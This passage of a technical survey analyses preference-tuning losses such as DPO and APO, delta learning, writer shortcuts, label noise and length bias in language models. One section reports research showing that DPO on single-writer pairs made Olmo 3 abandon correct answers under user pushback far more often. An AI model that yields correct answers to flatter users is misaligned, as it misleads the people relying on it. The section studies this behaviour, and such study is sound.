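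APO had no clear advantage in the broadest later test that includes it. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each loss separately on Llama and Mistral models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, trying at least six values of beta and four learning rates. They then tested the best settings on mathematics with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The most important factor was whether a loss compares the two answers, as DPO does, or scores each one separately, as APO-zero does.

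Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this difference to biases that vary from prompt to prompt. Such a bias cancels in DPO but not in a loss that scores the answers separately. The property that leaves DPO's direction undetermined may therefore also have a benefit, which anchoring the loss partly removes.

This study weakens the case for APO-zero as a generally better loss, as does Li's finding that no DPO variant reliably beat the original. The study provides less evidence about whether the loss should match the data, because Gorbatovski and colleagues tested APO-zero but not APO-down, and they mostly used standard datasets rather than varying how good the chosen answers were relative to the model.

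Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, had better results when it used APO to align its own released 3-billion-parameter model, described in *SmolLM3* (2025). Part of the preference data paired chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, a method that has its own problems. These chosen answers came from a model about ten times the size of SmolLM3, so APO-zero was the natural choice.

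Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports some of the experiments behind this decision. After one pass, APO-zero scored 15 to 20 points above the SFT model on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. It also did best overall on tests that the preference data did not target. The IFEval gain is relative to the SFT model, and the gap between APO-zero and DPO may be much smaller.

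A beta of 0.1 worked best for SmolLM3, and lower values left the model worse than before preference tuning. In the formulas for DPO and APO, a low beta lets the model move further from the reference model, although the playbook describes it as keeping the model close.

SmolLM3 also got worse at handling long texts. Hugging Face traced this mainly to an earlier stage of training on reasoning, but the preference data may have contributed because its examples were limited to 24,000 tokens. Averaging the model's parameters with those of an earlier checkpoint, at weights of 0.9 and 0.1, restored its long-text performance.

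CLAIR has been used separately from APO. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) credits on-policy data refined with CLAIR for its small models' strong instruction-following. The 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 79.6% on IFEval, against 72.4% for SmolLM3. The two models differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot show how much of that lead came from CLAIR.

Other developers have stayed with DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports tuning its 70-billion-parameter model with DPO on a fixed dataset, then on fresh samples. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses DPO with length normalisation.

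D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to score the answers beforehand, then choosing between APO-zero and APO-down for each pair instead of each dataset. A dataset that is weak on average can still contain many chosen answers that beat the model's own, and a single loss treats every pair alike. Pang and colleagues' MixDPO also sorts pairs, but by the gap between the two answers' ratings. Sorting pairs for APO would also require scores for the model's own answers to the same prompts, and those scores would go out of date as the model improved.

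## Shortcuts in the way preference pairs are produced

A contrastive loss also falls when a model learns irrelevant differences between chosen and rejected answers. This probably explains why CLAIR pairs worked so much better than Stronger Preferred pairs. The risk is greatest when one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, because anything that distinguishes the two models' answers then predicts the label.

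Developers build such datasets because they are cheap and need no judge. The larger model's answer counts as the better one. This makes more sense if a model learns mainly from the gap between the two answers than if it learns mainly from how good the chosen answer is.

### Better chosen answers or a wider gap

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits the result of DPO. The researchers took five answers to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the fine-tuned precursor of the openly documented model Tülu 3, on pairs of answers with different combinations of ranks. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.7% before DPO.

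| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. In another experiment, better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed about the same. Widening that gap while keeping the chosen answers identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

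However, training on the low-ranked answers doubled the win rate and produced more than half of the total gain. The chosen answers also had a much weaker effect on some other tests, such as GSM8K, where all seven runs scored between 78.6% and 80.8%.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) argues that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. It proposes that preference tuning can improve a model even when both answers are worse than the model's own, as long as the chosen one is better than the rejected one in some informative way. The gain from 76.0% to 81.5% in school mathematics, described in the previous section, comes from one of the paper's runs.

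Their simplest experiment defined a better answer as one with more bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections per answer before training.

| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Sections the model wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | none used | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards three sections, whereas DPO trained it to add more, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. This supports the hypothesis and shows how far DPO can exaggerate a feature of style.

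The full-scale test started from the same Tülu model, which averaged 57.2 across 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's own preference data uses answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models and always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Training on pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter models raised it from 57.2 to 59.3, even though the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which produced the preferred answers, scored only 45.8.

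They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but only until it reached roughly the level of the model in training.

Preference tuning made the model worse when the chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected answers came from a model with either 32 billion or 14 billion parameters. In both runs, the chosen and rejected answers both became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, since the model then learns to avoid good behaviour.

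The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that widening the gap eventually stops helping, and the narrowest gaps that Pan and colleagues tested may already have been wide enough. But they disagree on whether improving the chosen answers still helps once those answers are better than the model's own. Any further benefit may appear mainly on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares whole answers.

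### One formula supports both conclusions

Pan and colleagues derive the model that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently. Let $c(y \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ among the chosen answers and $d(y \mid x)$ its probability among the rejected ones. Then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{c(y \mid x)}{d(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

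They infer from this that a model can't become much better than the chosen answers it is trained on. That holds in their example, where beta is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected answers, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $d$ cancel and the optimum is exactly $c$. It may not hold when other models write the rejected answers.

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are good, compared with 50% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones. The odds of a good answer are then 1 to 1 among the chosen answers and 3 to 7 among the rejected ones, so they are 2.33 times as high among the chosen. With beta at 1, the optimum multiplies the model's own odds of 7 to 3 by this factor, which raises its share of good answers to 84%. The model ends up better than both sources, as delta learning predicts. If the model writes the rejected answers itself, the factor is 0.43 and its share falls to 50%,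 the same as among the chosen answers.

The same calculation applies to features that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the chosen writer uses bullet points in 90% of answers and the rejected writer in 20%. The odds now differ by a factor of 36, so a model that used bullet points half the time would end up using them 97% of the time. The push towards bullet points is much stronger than the push towards good answers. (With beta at 0.1, both factors are raised to the tenth power, so real training stops long before it reaches the optimum.)

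Geng and colleagues' own theory includes a term for this risk. They study a simple classifier in which every model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its strength is the cosine of its angle to the ideal direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the strengths of the trained model, the chosen writer and the rejected writer. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the trained model very probably improves if

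$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how closely the difference between the two writers' errors lines up with the trained model's own errors. Random errors in a high-dimensional space are almost unrelated, so $s$ is usually close to zero. But language models learn from overlapping data and share many habits, so their errors may be less independent than the theory assumes.

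### How well a habit predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a single habit reveals about the label. Suppose the chosen writer shows some feature in a share $p$ of its answers and the rejected writer in a share $q$, independently of each other. Someone who sees only this feature guesses that the answer with it is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both answers or neither have it. With $p$ above $q$, the guess is right with probability

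$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)$$

If $q$ is larger, the opposite guess works equally well, so the general formula is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p-q|$.

For the bullet points, $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.2:

| Which answers have bullet points | Share of pairs | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 72% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% | 0% |
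| Both | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 9% |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | 85% |

In the earlier example, where 50% of the chosen and 30% of the rejected answers were good, quality predicts the label only 60% of the time. More data from the same two writers would not change these percentages.

Averages over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut. Suppose one writer uses bullet points in 90% of responses to mathematics prompts and 20% of responses to coding prompts, while the other writer does the reverse. If there are equally many prompts of each kind, both writers use bullet points 55% of the time overall, and the feature looks harmless. But within each subject it predicts the label with 85% accuracy, and a language model can easily tell mathematics from code, so it can use the shortcut.

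When many models write the answers and a judge picks the better one on quality alone, the answer with more bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so such differences between models tend to cancel out. They do not cancel out if the better models in the pool share a habit, or if the judge favors that habit.

### Single pairs against a judged pool

To test this, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Several models had written its answers, and a judge model had ranked them. The team kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of a single pair of models from the same family, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. They did this for five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They later mixed answers from nine models, sorting the models into three tiers by benchmark scores instead of using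 a judge.

The table shows the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points, after DPO with length normalisation.

| Starting model | Original judged data | Single pairs (average of five) | Nine writers, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
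| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

None of the five pairs worked well for the OLMo model; results ranged from −0.88 to +0.67. The OLMo 2 pairs did badly even though their chosen answers were not systematically longer, so length can't be the only shortcut.

The single-pair runs looked better during training, with reward accuracy about 27% higher than in the runs on judged data, and larger margins. Curci and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models exploited differences between the writers. However, replacing the answers changed the gap in quality as well as the number of writers, and a 32-billion-parameter model's answers may also be easier to tell from a 0.6-billion-parameter model's because they are much better.

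Curci and colleagues also tried to tell chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K problems using 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and ways of marking the final answer. A simple classifier reached an AUROC of 83% on one single-pair dataset and 100% on another, which they picked as an extreme case. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so guessing would give 50%. This shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the models used it. They did not remove these features and retrain the models, which they considered impractical for such a varied dataset.

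Using nine writers helped three of the four models, but closed only about 16% to 39% of the gap to the judged data for those three. Most of the improvement was on IFEval, the instruction-following test. Because this experiment also introduced new writers and a new way of ranking them, a mixture of seven writers from the earlier pairs is a cleaner test of diversity. That mixture beat the average single pair by less than 0.4 points in three cases and was slightly worse in the fourth.

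The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Rates that suited the judged data often damaged models trained on single pairs, so Curci and colleagues added lower rates. Some of the near-zero results may therefore come from runs that hardly changed the model. The study shows convincingly that single pairs can do much worse than judged data, but its evidence that style shortcuts are the cause is weaker.

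### Why Olmo 3 could succeed with such data

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning on a large scale to train Olmo 3, a family of fully open models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter model contains 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations.

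*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the judged pairs initially gave no improvement over the OLMo 2 preference data, even though better models had written the answers. The pairs worked much better once the developers built them with a large gap in quality between the two answers. Judged pairs and single-writer pairs improved the model on different tasks, and combining them gave the best overall result.

The choice of writers does not explain this success, because Curci and colleagues tested the same combination, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, and it improved their OLMo model by only 0.67 points. The judged half of the Olmo 3 data plausibly weakened the shortcuts. If bullet points appear in 90% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected answers in half of the pairs, and equally often in both answers of the other half, they predict whether an answer was chosen with 67.5% accuracy, down from 85% in the first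 half alone. But nobody has tested whether this dilution made the difference.

It also can't explain why Geng and colleagues succeeded without any judged pairs. When they had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, about a fifth of the labels changed. This should have weakened the link between writer and label, yet the average score was 62.9 instead of 63.4, which suggests that the link did little harm in their setup. Their starting models were larger than those in most of the runs by Curci and colleagues, and their prompts and writers were different. No experiment has separated these factors.

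### A trait that no single pair displays

Preference tuning can have unwanted side effects even when benchmark scores are good. Blank and colleagues measured how often Olmo 3 gives up a correct answer when the user objects, which they call sycophantic agreement. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?". The 7-billion-parameter model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

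The single-writer pairs caused most of the increase. Training on them alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the judged pairs alone caused less than half the increase from the full data. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the single-writer pairs reduced the rate to 0.6%. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers, is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy rates. This fits the theory because the ratio of the two writers' answer probabilities determines the DPO optimum. But larger models tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so the ratio of sycophancy rates may partly reflect a general difference in capability.

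The training data contains almost nothing that resembles sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and none shows a model giving in to a mistaken objection. Chosen answers were no more likely to agree with the user than rejected ones. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method linked most closely to sycophancy, but sycophancy did not fall. The trait seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, since 75,000 randomly selected single-writer pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect.

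KTO, IPO, SimPO, both APO losses and ORPO (which adds a contrastive term to SFT) all produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. SFT on the chosen answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Tülu 3's original judged data slightly reduced sycophancy, but replacing its answers with ones written by the two Qwen3 models more than doubled it. Blank and colleagues suggest using models with similar rates of sycophancy to write the answers, but a developer can only match models on traits it has thought to measure.

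### Which differences help with reasoning

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (*Decomposing the Delta*, 2026) distinguish the capability gap between the models that write the chosen and rejected responses from the quality gap within each pair. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model with DPO on mathematics problems. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote all the rejected solutions, and models with 4 to 49 billion parameters wrote the chosen ones. Using a stronger model for the chosen solutions made little difference to mathematics scores but steadily improved results in science and coding.

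In another experiment, Lee and colleagues had a single model write both solutions in each pair, which removes any shortcut based on the writer's identity. They built four datasets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect final answers. The starting model scored about 71.1% in mathematics, and training on any of the four raised this to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Training the model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones gave the largest gain, but even training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones helped.

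They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. That is possible, but the result is hard to reconcile with learning from the gap, since reversing the labels should usually reverse what the model learns, as it did in Geng and colleagues' experiments. The gains may partly come from a general effect of DPO training, and training on randomly labelled pairs would help test this. The differences between the four datasets are also small, at 1.1 points or less.

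To find out which aspects of reasoning matter, Lee and colleagues had a judge model rate each solution on five of them, including factual accuracy, arithmetic and step coherence (whether each step follows from the last). Selecting pairs with a large gap in step coherence gave the most consistent results. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in any one aspect worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

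### Wrong labels

Labels that mark the larger model's response as better are often wrong for individual pairs. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), only about a fifth of the pairs could be checked against known answers, because in most of the rest both responses were wrong. Among the pairs that could be checked, the size-based label was correct for 84.5% to 89.1% of those from AI agent tasks but about 66.5% of those from reasoning tasks. Training a stronger model to prefer a larger search agent's responses over those of a smaller one from the same family lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

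DPO can give wrong labels too much influence because it weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, note that this weight approaches 1 when the model strongly favours the rejected answer. A model that has learned from the correct labels will often favour the rejected answer in a mislabelled pair, and DPO then gives that pair the most weight.

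Suppose 10% of the pairs are mislabelled. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the mislabelled pairs account for 10% of the total weight. Later, the correctly labelled pairs might have a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.12, while the mislabelled pairs have a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88. The mislabelled pairs then account for 45% of the total weight. IPO has a similar problem, because its squared loss pushes harder the further a pair is from the target. APO-zero is less affected, because its push on an answer fades once that answer's reward is far from zero in either direction.

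Random labelling errors may do only limited harm if training is short and most labels are right. When Geng and colleagues relabelled preference pairs with GPT-4o, about a fifth of the labels changed but the average result did not improve, although GPT-4o's labels were not necessarily more accurate.

It is hard to measure how well data cleaning works, because preference data has no ground truth that shows which labels are wrong. Yeh and Li's (2025) benchmark in *Clean First, Align Later* therefore compares cleaning methods by how well aligned the resulting models are. Developers ultimately care about alignment, but a better model doesn't prove that the method found the errors, because removing pairs also changes the mix of topics and the amount of training. Yeh and Li suggest that a dataset with some verified labels would allow a direct test. Correcting labels also can't remove a shortcut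 when the labels are already right, as when the larger model's answer really is better in every pair.

### Whether difficult pairs hurt

Researchers disagree about whether to train on pairs whose answers are hard to rank. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) call a pair difficult if its validation loss is high. In their experiments with four SFT models on UltraFeedback, training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%, which suggests that such pairs should be left out.

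Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3-8B on three groups of 5,000 pairs, divided by the gap between the two answers' quality ratings. The results got worse as the gap narrowed. But their tests of Gao and colleagues' filtering method gave mixed results. The method's length-corrected win rate was slightly below plain DPO's on Llama-3-8B (8.85% against 9.37%) and slightly above it on Qwen-2.5-7B (3.12% against 2.38%). On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was 3.25% against 19.53%, a difference so large that it probably reflects a failed run.

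Qi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They used a separate model, already tuned with DPO, to calculate each pair's implicit reward gap and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table shows length-corrected win rates after training a Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84% | 16.58% | 17.92% |
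| Skywork | 18.13% | 19.60% | 20.56% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44% | 17.53% | 18.41% |
| RLHFlow | 18.74% | 18.57% | 19.85% |

The selected pairs beat a random selection by about one point on every dataset. Random selection also performed nearly as well as the full dataset, and on Skywork it did better. A small subset that matches the full dataset is therefore weak evidence that the selection rule works. The same applies to the 5,000 reasoning pairs selected by Lee and colleagues.

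Qi and colleagues justify this method by arguing that pairs with a small margin have larger gradients, so the model learns more from them. The argument is incomplete because DPO's weight depends on the margin under the model being trained, which starts at zero for every pair, and they measured the margin with a different model. They also selected pairs starting from the most negative margin, which favours pairs where that other model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. Some of these pairs are probably mislabelled, while others may correct a mistake that many models make.

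The conflicting results may come partly from these different definitions of difficulty. A model can easily separate two answers by style even when their quality ratings are nearly equal. It can also have a high loss on a pair with very different ratings because it cannot recognise the better answer. No study has compared all three measures on the same data and starting model.

MixDPO, the method of Pang and colleagues, switches to SFT for "difficult" pairs, meaning those with similar ratings. Its results also depend heavily on the rating gap below which a pair counts as difficult. Its win rate was 14.42% when about a tenth of the pairs counted as difficult. The win rate fell to 6.48% when the threshold was doubled, and to 3.80%, almost the starting model's level, when half of the pairs counted as difficult. Many pairs with only a moderate gap therefore seem more useful for comparison than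 for imitation.

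## Why preference-tuned models write longer answers

Length is easy to measure, and researchers have studied it more than any other habit of preference-tuned models. After DPO, models often write much longer answers, and the increase can far exceed the length difference between chosen and rejected answers in the training data. One cause is that people and judge models tend to prefer longer answers, so length helps predict the label. The other is that DPO sums log-ratios over tokens, so a small change in every token's probability has a larger total effect on a long answer than on a short one.

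### Length in the labels

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measured the preference for length in MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 judgements by 227 annotators. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the annotators chose the longer one 73% of the time.

GPT-4 also tends to favour the longer of two comparable answers, sometimes even when that answer is wrong, according to earlier research summarised in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026).

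Not every labeller prefers longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They had a language model lengthen correct solutions from about 171 words to 477, then checked how often each reward model still scored them above an incorrect solution. An older reward model favoured the lengthened solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalised them and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Labels from a reward model that penalises length could teach a language model to write answers that are too short.

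### How a sum over tokens turns length into margin

Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected answer has 100. If the log-probability of every token rises by 0.02 nats, the chosen answer gains 6 nats and the rejected one gains 2. The gap widens by 4 nats, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the lengths are swapped, a uniform fall of 0.02 nats per token also widens the gap by 4 nats, because the rejected answer loses 6 nats and the chosen one loses 2.

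A model can produce such a rise by becoming less likely to stop. Suppose an answer can end after every 20 tokens, and the model stops at each of these points with a probability of 40%. If training cuts this to 10%, the probability of continuing rises from 60% to 90%, a gain of 0.41 nats at each point or about 0.02 nats per token. The 300-token answer continues past 14 of these points and the 100-token answer past 4, so the gap again widens by about 4 nats. The lower probability of stopping doesn't affect the gap, because each answer stops once and so loses the same amount. This training also raises the average length of the model's own answers from 50 tokens to 200.

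The sum gives the model an easy way to widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers, but it favours long answers only because the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer. If the rejected answer were the longer one equally often and by as much, the same change would widen the gap in half of the pairs and narrow it in the other half.

### How a small imbalance can double the length

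Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) first systematically studied length under DPO in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two human-labeled datasets, TL;DR (summaries) and HH (conversations with an assistant). For each dataset, they trained models with beta at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled 256 answers from each model.

The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller beta made their answers longer.

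Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum shows how a 5% difference in length could become a doubling. The spread of lengths in HH is close to what would result if every token had the same small chance of ending the answer, about 1 in 79.6 for chosen answers and 1 in 75.7 for rejected ones. If the two kinds of answer differ only in this respect and the starting model's answers average 78 tokens, the average at the optimum is 87 tokens with beta at 0.5 and 158 tokens with beta at 0.1. With beta at 0.05, the optimum has no finite average length. Real runs stop well before the optimum, so the close match to a doubling at 0.1 may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a small beta can greatly magnify a slight imbalance.

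On HH with beta at 0.1, the DPO model's answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of the first epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point. Further training only made the answers longer and moved the model further from the reference. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for length and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

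Park and colleagues also tested whether the implicit reward correlated with length. It had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained models had written. They conclude that the length bias appears when the model moves beyond its training data, much as it does in RLHF when a policy exploits a reward model.

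But part of this correlation follows from how the reward is defined. When a model writes an answer, the average log-ratio per token is its KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative. Ferrara and colleagues' smaller DPO model drifted by 0.033 nats per token, which gives an expected log-ratio of 13 nats for a 400-token answer and 3 nats for a 100-token answer. Any model that has drifted will therefore tend to give its own longer answers higher implicit rewards, even if it has learned no preference for length. The doubling in length is stronger evidence than this correlation.

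### How much the loss contributes

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the sum over tokens is itself a cause. They say DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter, and that the overestimated pairs then contribute more to training. This last claim is only partly right, because a longer answer does contribute more token gradients, but DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows.

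Their main experiment is more convincing. They took 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in which the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one, and 27,000 in which it was shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each set with DPO and with SamPO, their own loss, which counts the same number of tokens from both answers. The table gives each trained model's average score on five benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 49.7.

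| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO on the pairs with shorter chosen answers cut the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, from 37.2% to 6.0%. This fits the arithmetic above, since DPO can separate such pairs by lowering token probabilities in general. SamPO used the same labels and kept the IFEval score at 33.9%, so DPO's sum over tokens probably caused most of the drop.

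It is unclear how much of the usual growth in length comes from summing over tokens, because two changes meant to cancel the sum's effect gave very different results. On the full dataset, DPO lengthened the model's answers from 262 to 372 tokens. SamPO reduced them to 339, removing 30% of the increase, while a variant that averages over tokens reduced them to 283, removing 81%.

### Penalties, averages and samples

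Most remedies change the quantity inside DPO's log-sigmoid. Here $n$ is an answer's length in tokens, and $\rho_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$.

| Loss | Quantity inside the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)$ |
| R-DPO | $\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l) + \alpha(n_w - n_l)$ |
| Length-normalised DPO | $\beta\left(\rho_w/n_w - \rho_l/n_l\right)$ |
| SamPO | $\beta\left(\sum_{t \in S_w}\rho_{w,t} - \sum_{t \in S_l}\rho_{l,t}\right)$ |

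Park and colleagues derive R-DPO by subtracting a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The penalty enters the loss with a plus sign, which has the intended effect of giving less initial weight to pairs whose chosen answer is longer. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the quantity inside the log-sigmoid starts at 1 instead of 0. Length already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair's initial weight drops from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

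In experiments, R-DPO kept answers much closer to the SFT model's length than plain DPO did. At the same beta, the two methods' win rates differed only slightly, and not significantly. Plain DPO gave short answers only when beta was raised to 0.5, which also limited what the model learned. R-DPO reached the same lengths with a smaller beta, and its win rates at those lengths were close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. The R-DPO models had also drifted further from the reference model than the DPO models with equally long answers, so length is a poor measure of drift.

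Length-normalised DPO replaces each response's summed log-ratio with its average per token. If every token's log-ratio rises by 0.02 nats, both averages rise by 0.02 and the gap between them stays the same. SimPO also uses averages, but without a reference model. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits length-normalised DPO to Ahrabian and colleagues.

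Averaging also effectively divides beta by the answer's length. *Limite 1B* sets beta to 5, which amounts to 0.1 per nat for a 50-token answer but 0.017 for a 300-token one. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalisation to its own loss clearly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks, and notes that normalising effectively reduces beta. The lower scores may therefore be due more to a badly set beta than to a flaw in averaging.

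SamPO keeps every token of the shorter answer and a random sample of equal size from the longer one. In the table, $S_w$ and $S_l$ are these two sets of tokens. For the 300-token and 100-token answers, both sums have 100 terms, so a uniform rise adds 2 nats to each. On average, SamPO's gap equals the shorter answer's length times the difference between the two per-token averages. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling to averaging because averaging smooths out the differences between tokens.

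SamPO and length-normalised DPO don't fully remove the incentive to keep writing. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of stopping from 40% to 10% adds 0.41 to the margin under DPO with beta at 0.1. It still adds about 0.12 on average under SamPO with the same beta, and 0.06 under length-normalised DPO with beta at 5. When the loss averages or samples tokens, the lower probability of the final stop hurts the short answer more than the long one, because that token makes up a larger share of the short answer. The labels also still favour longer answers, and changing how the loss adds up tokens can't correct that.

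Lu and colleagues compared these methods on Tulu2-13B-SFT. The last two columns give win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Average length in tokens | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 262 | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 372 | 10.7% | 15.0% |
| DPO, updating the reference model | 400 | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| R-DPO | 250 | 7.5% | 13.4% |
| SimPO | 336 | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Averaging over tokens | 283 | 9.2% | 14.5% |
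| SamPO | 339 | 11.8% | 17.6% |

SamPO had the highest length-corrected win rate, while R-DPO and averaging gave shorter answers but somewhat lower win rates. These rankings do not hold for every model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been preference-tuned, DPO left the length unchanged at about 420 tokens, and SimPO's corrected win rate of 31.3% nearly matched SamPO's 32.0%.

For HH, Lu and colleagues used the same small Pythia model as Park and colleagues. DPO's answers averaged 250 tokens, SamPO's 113 and SimPO's only 15. On TL;DR, however, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54.

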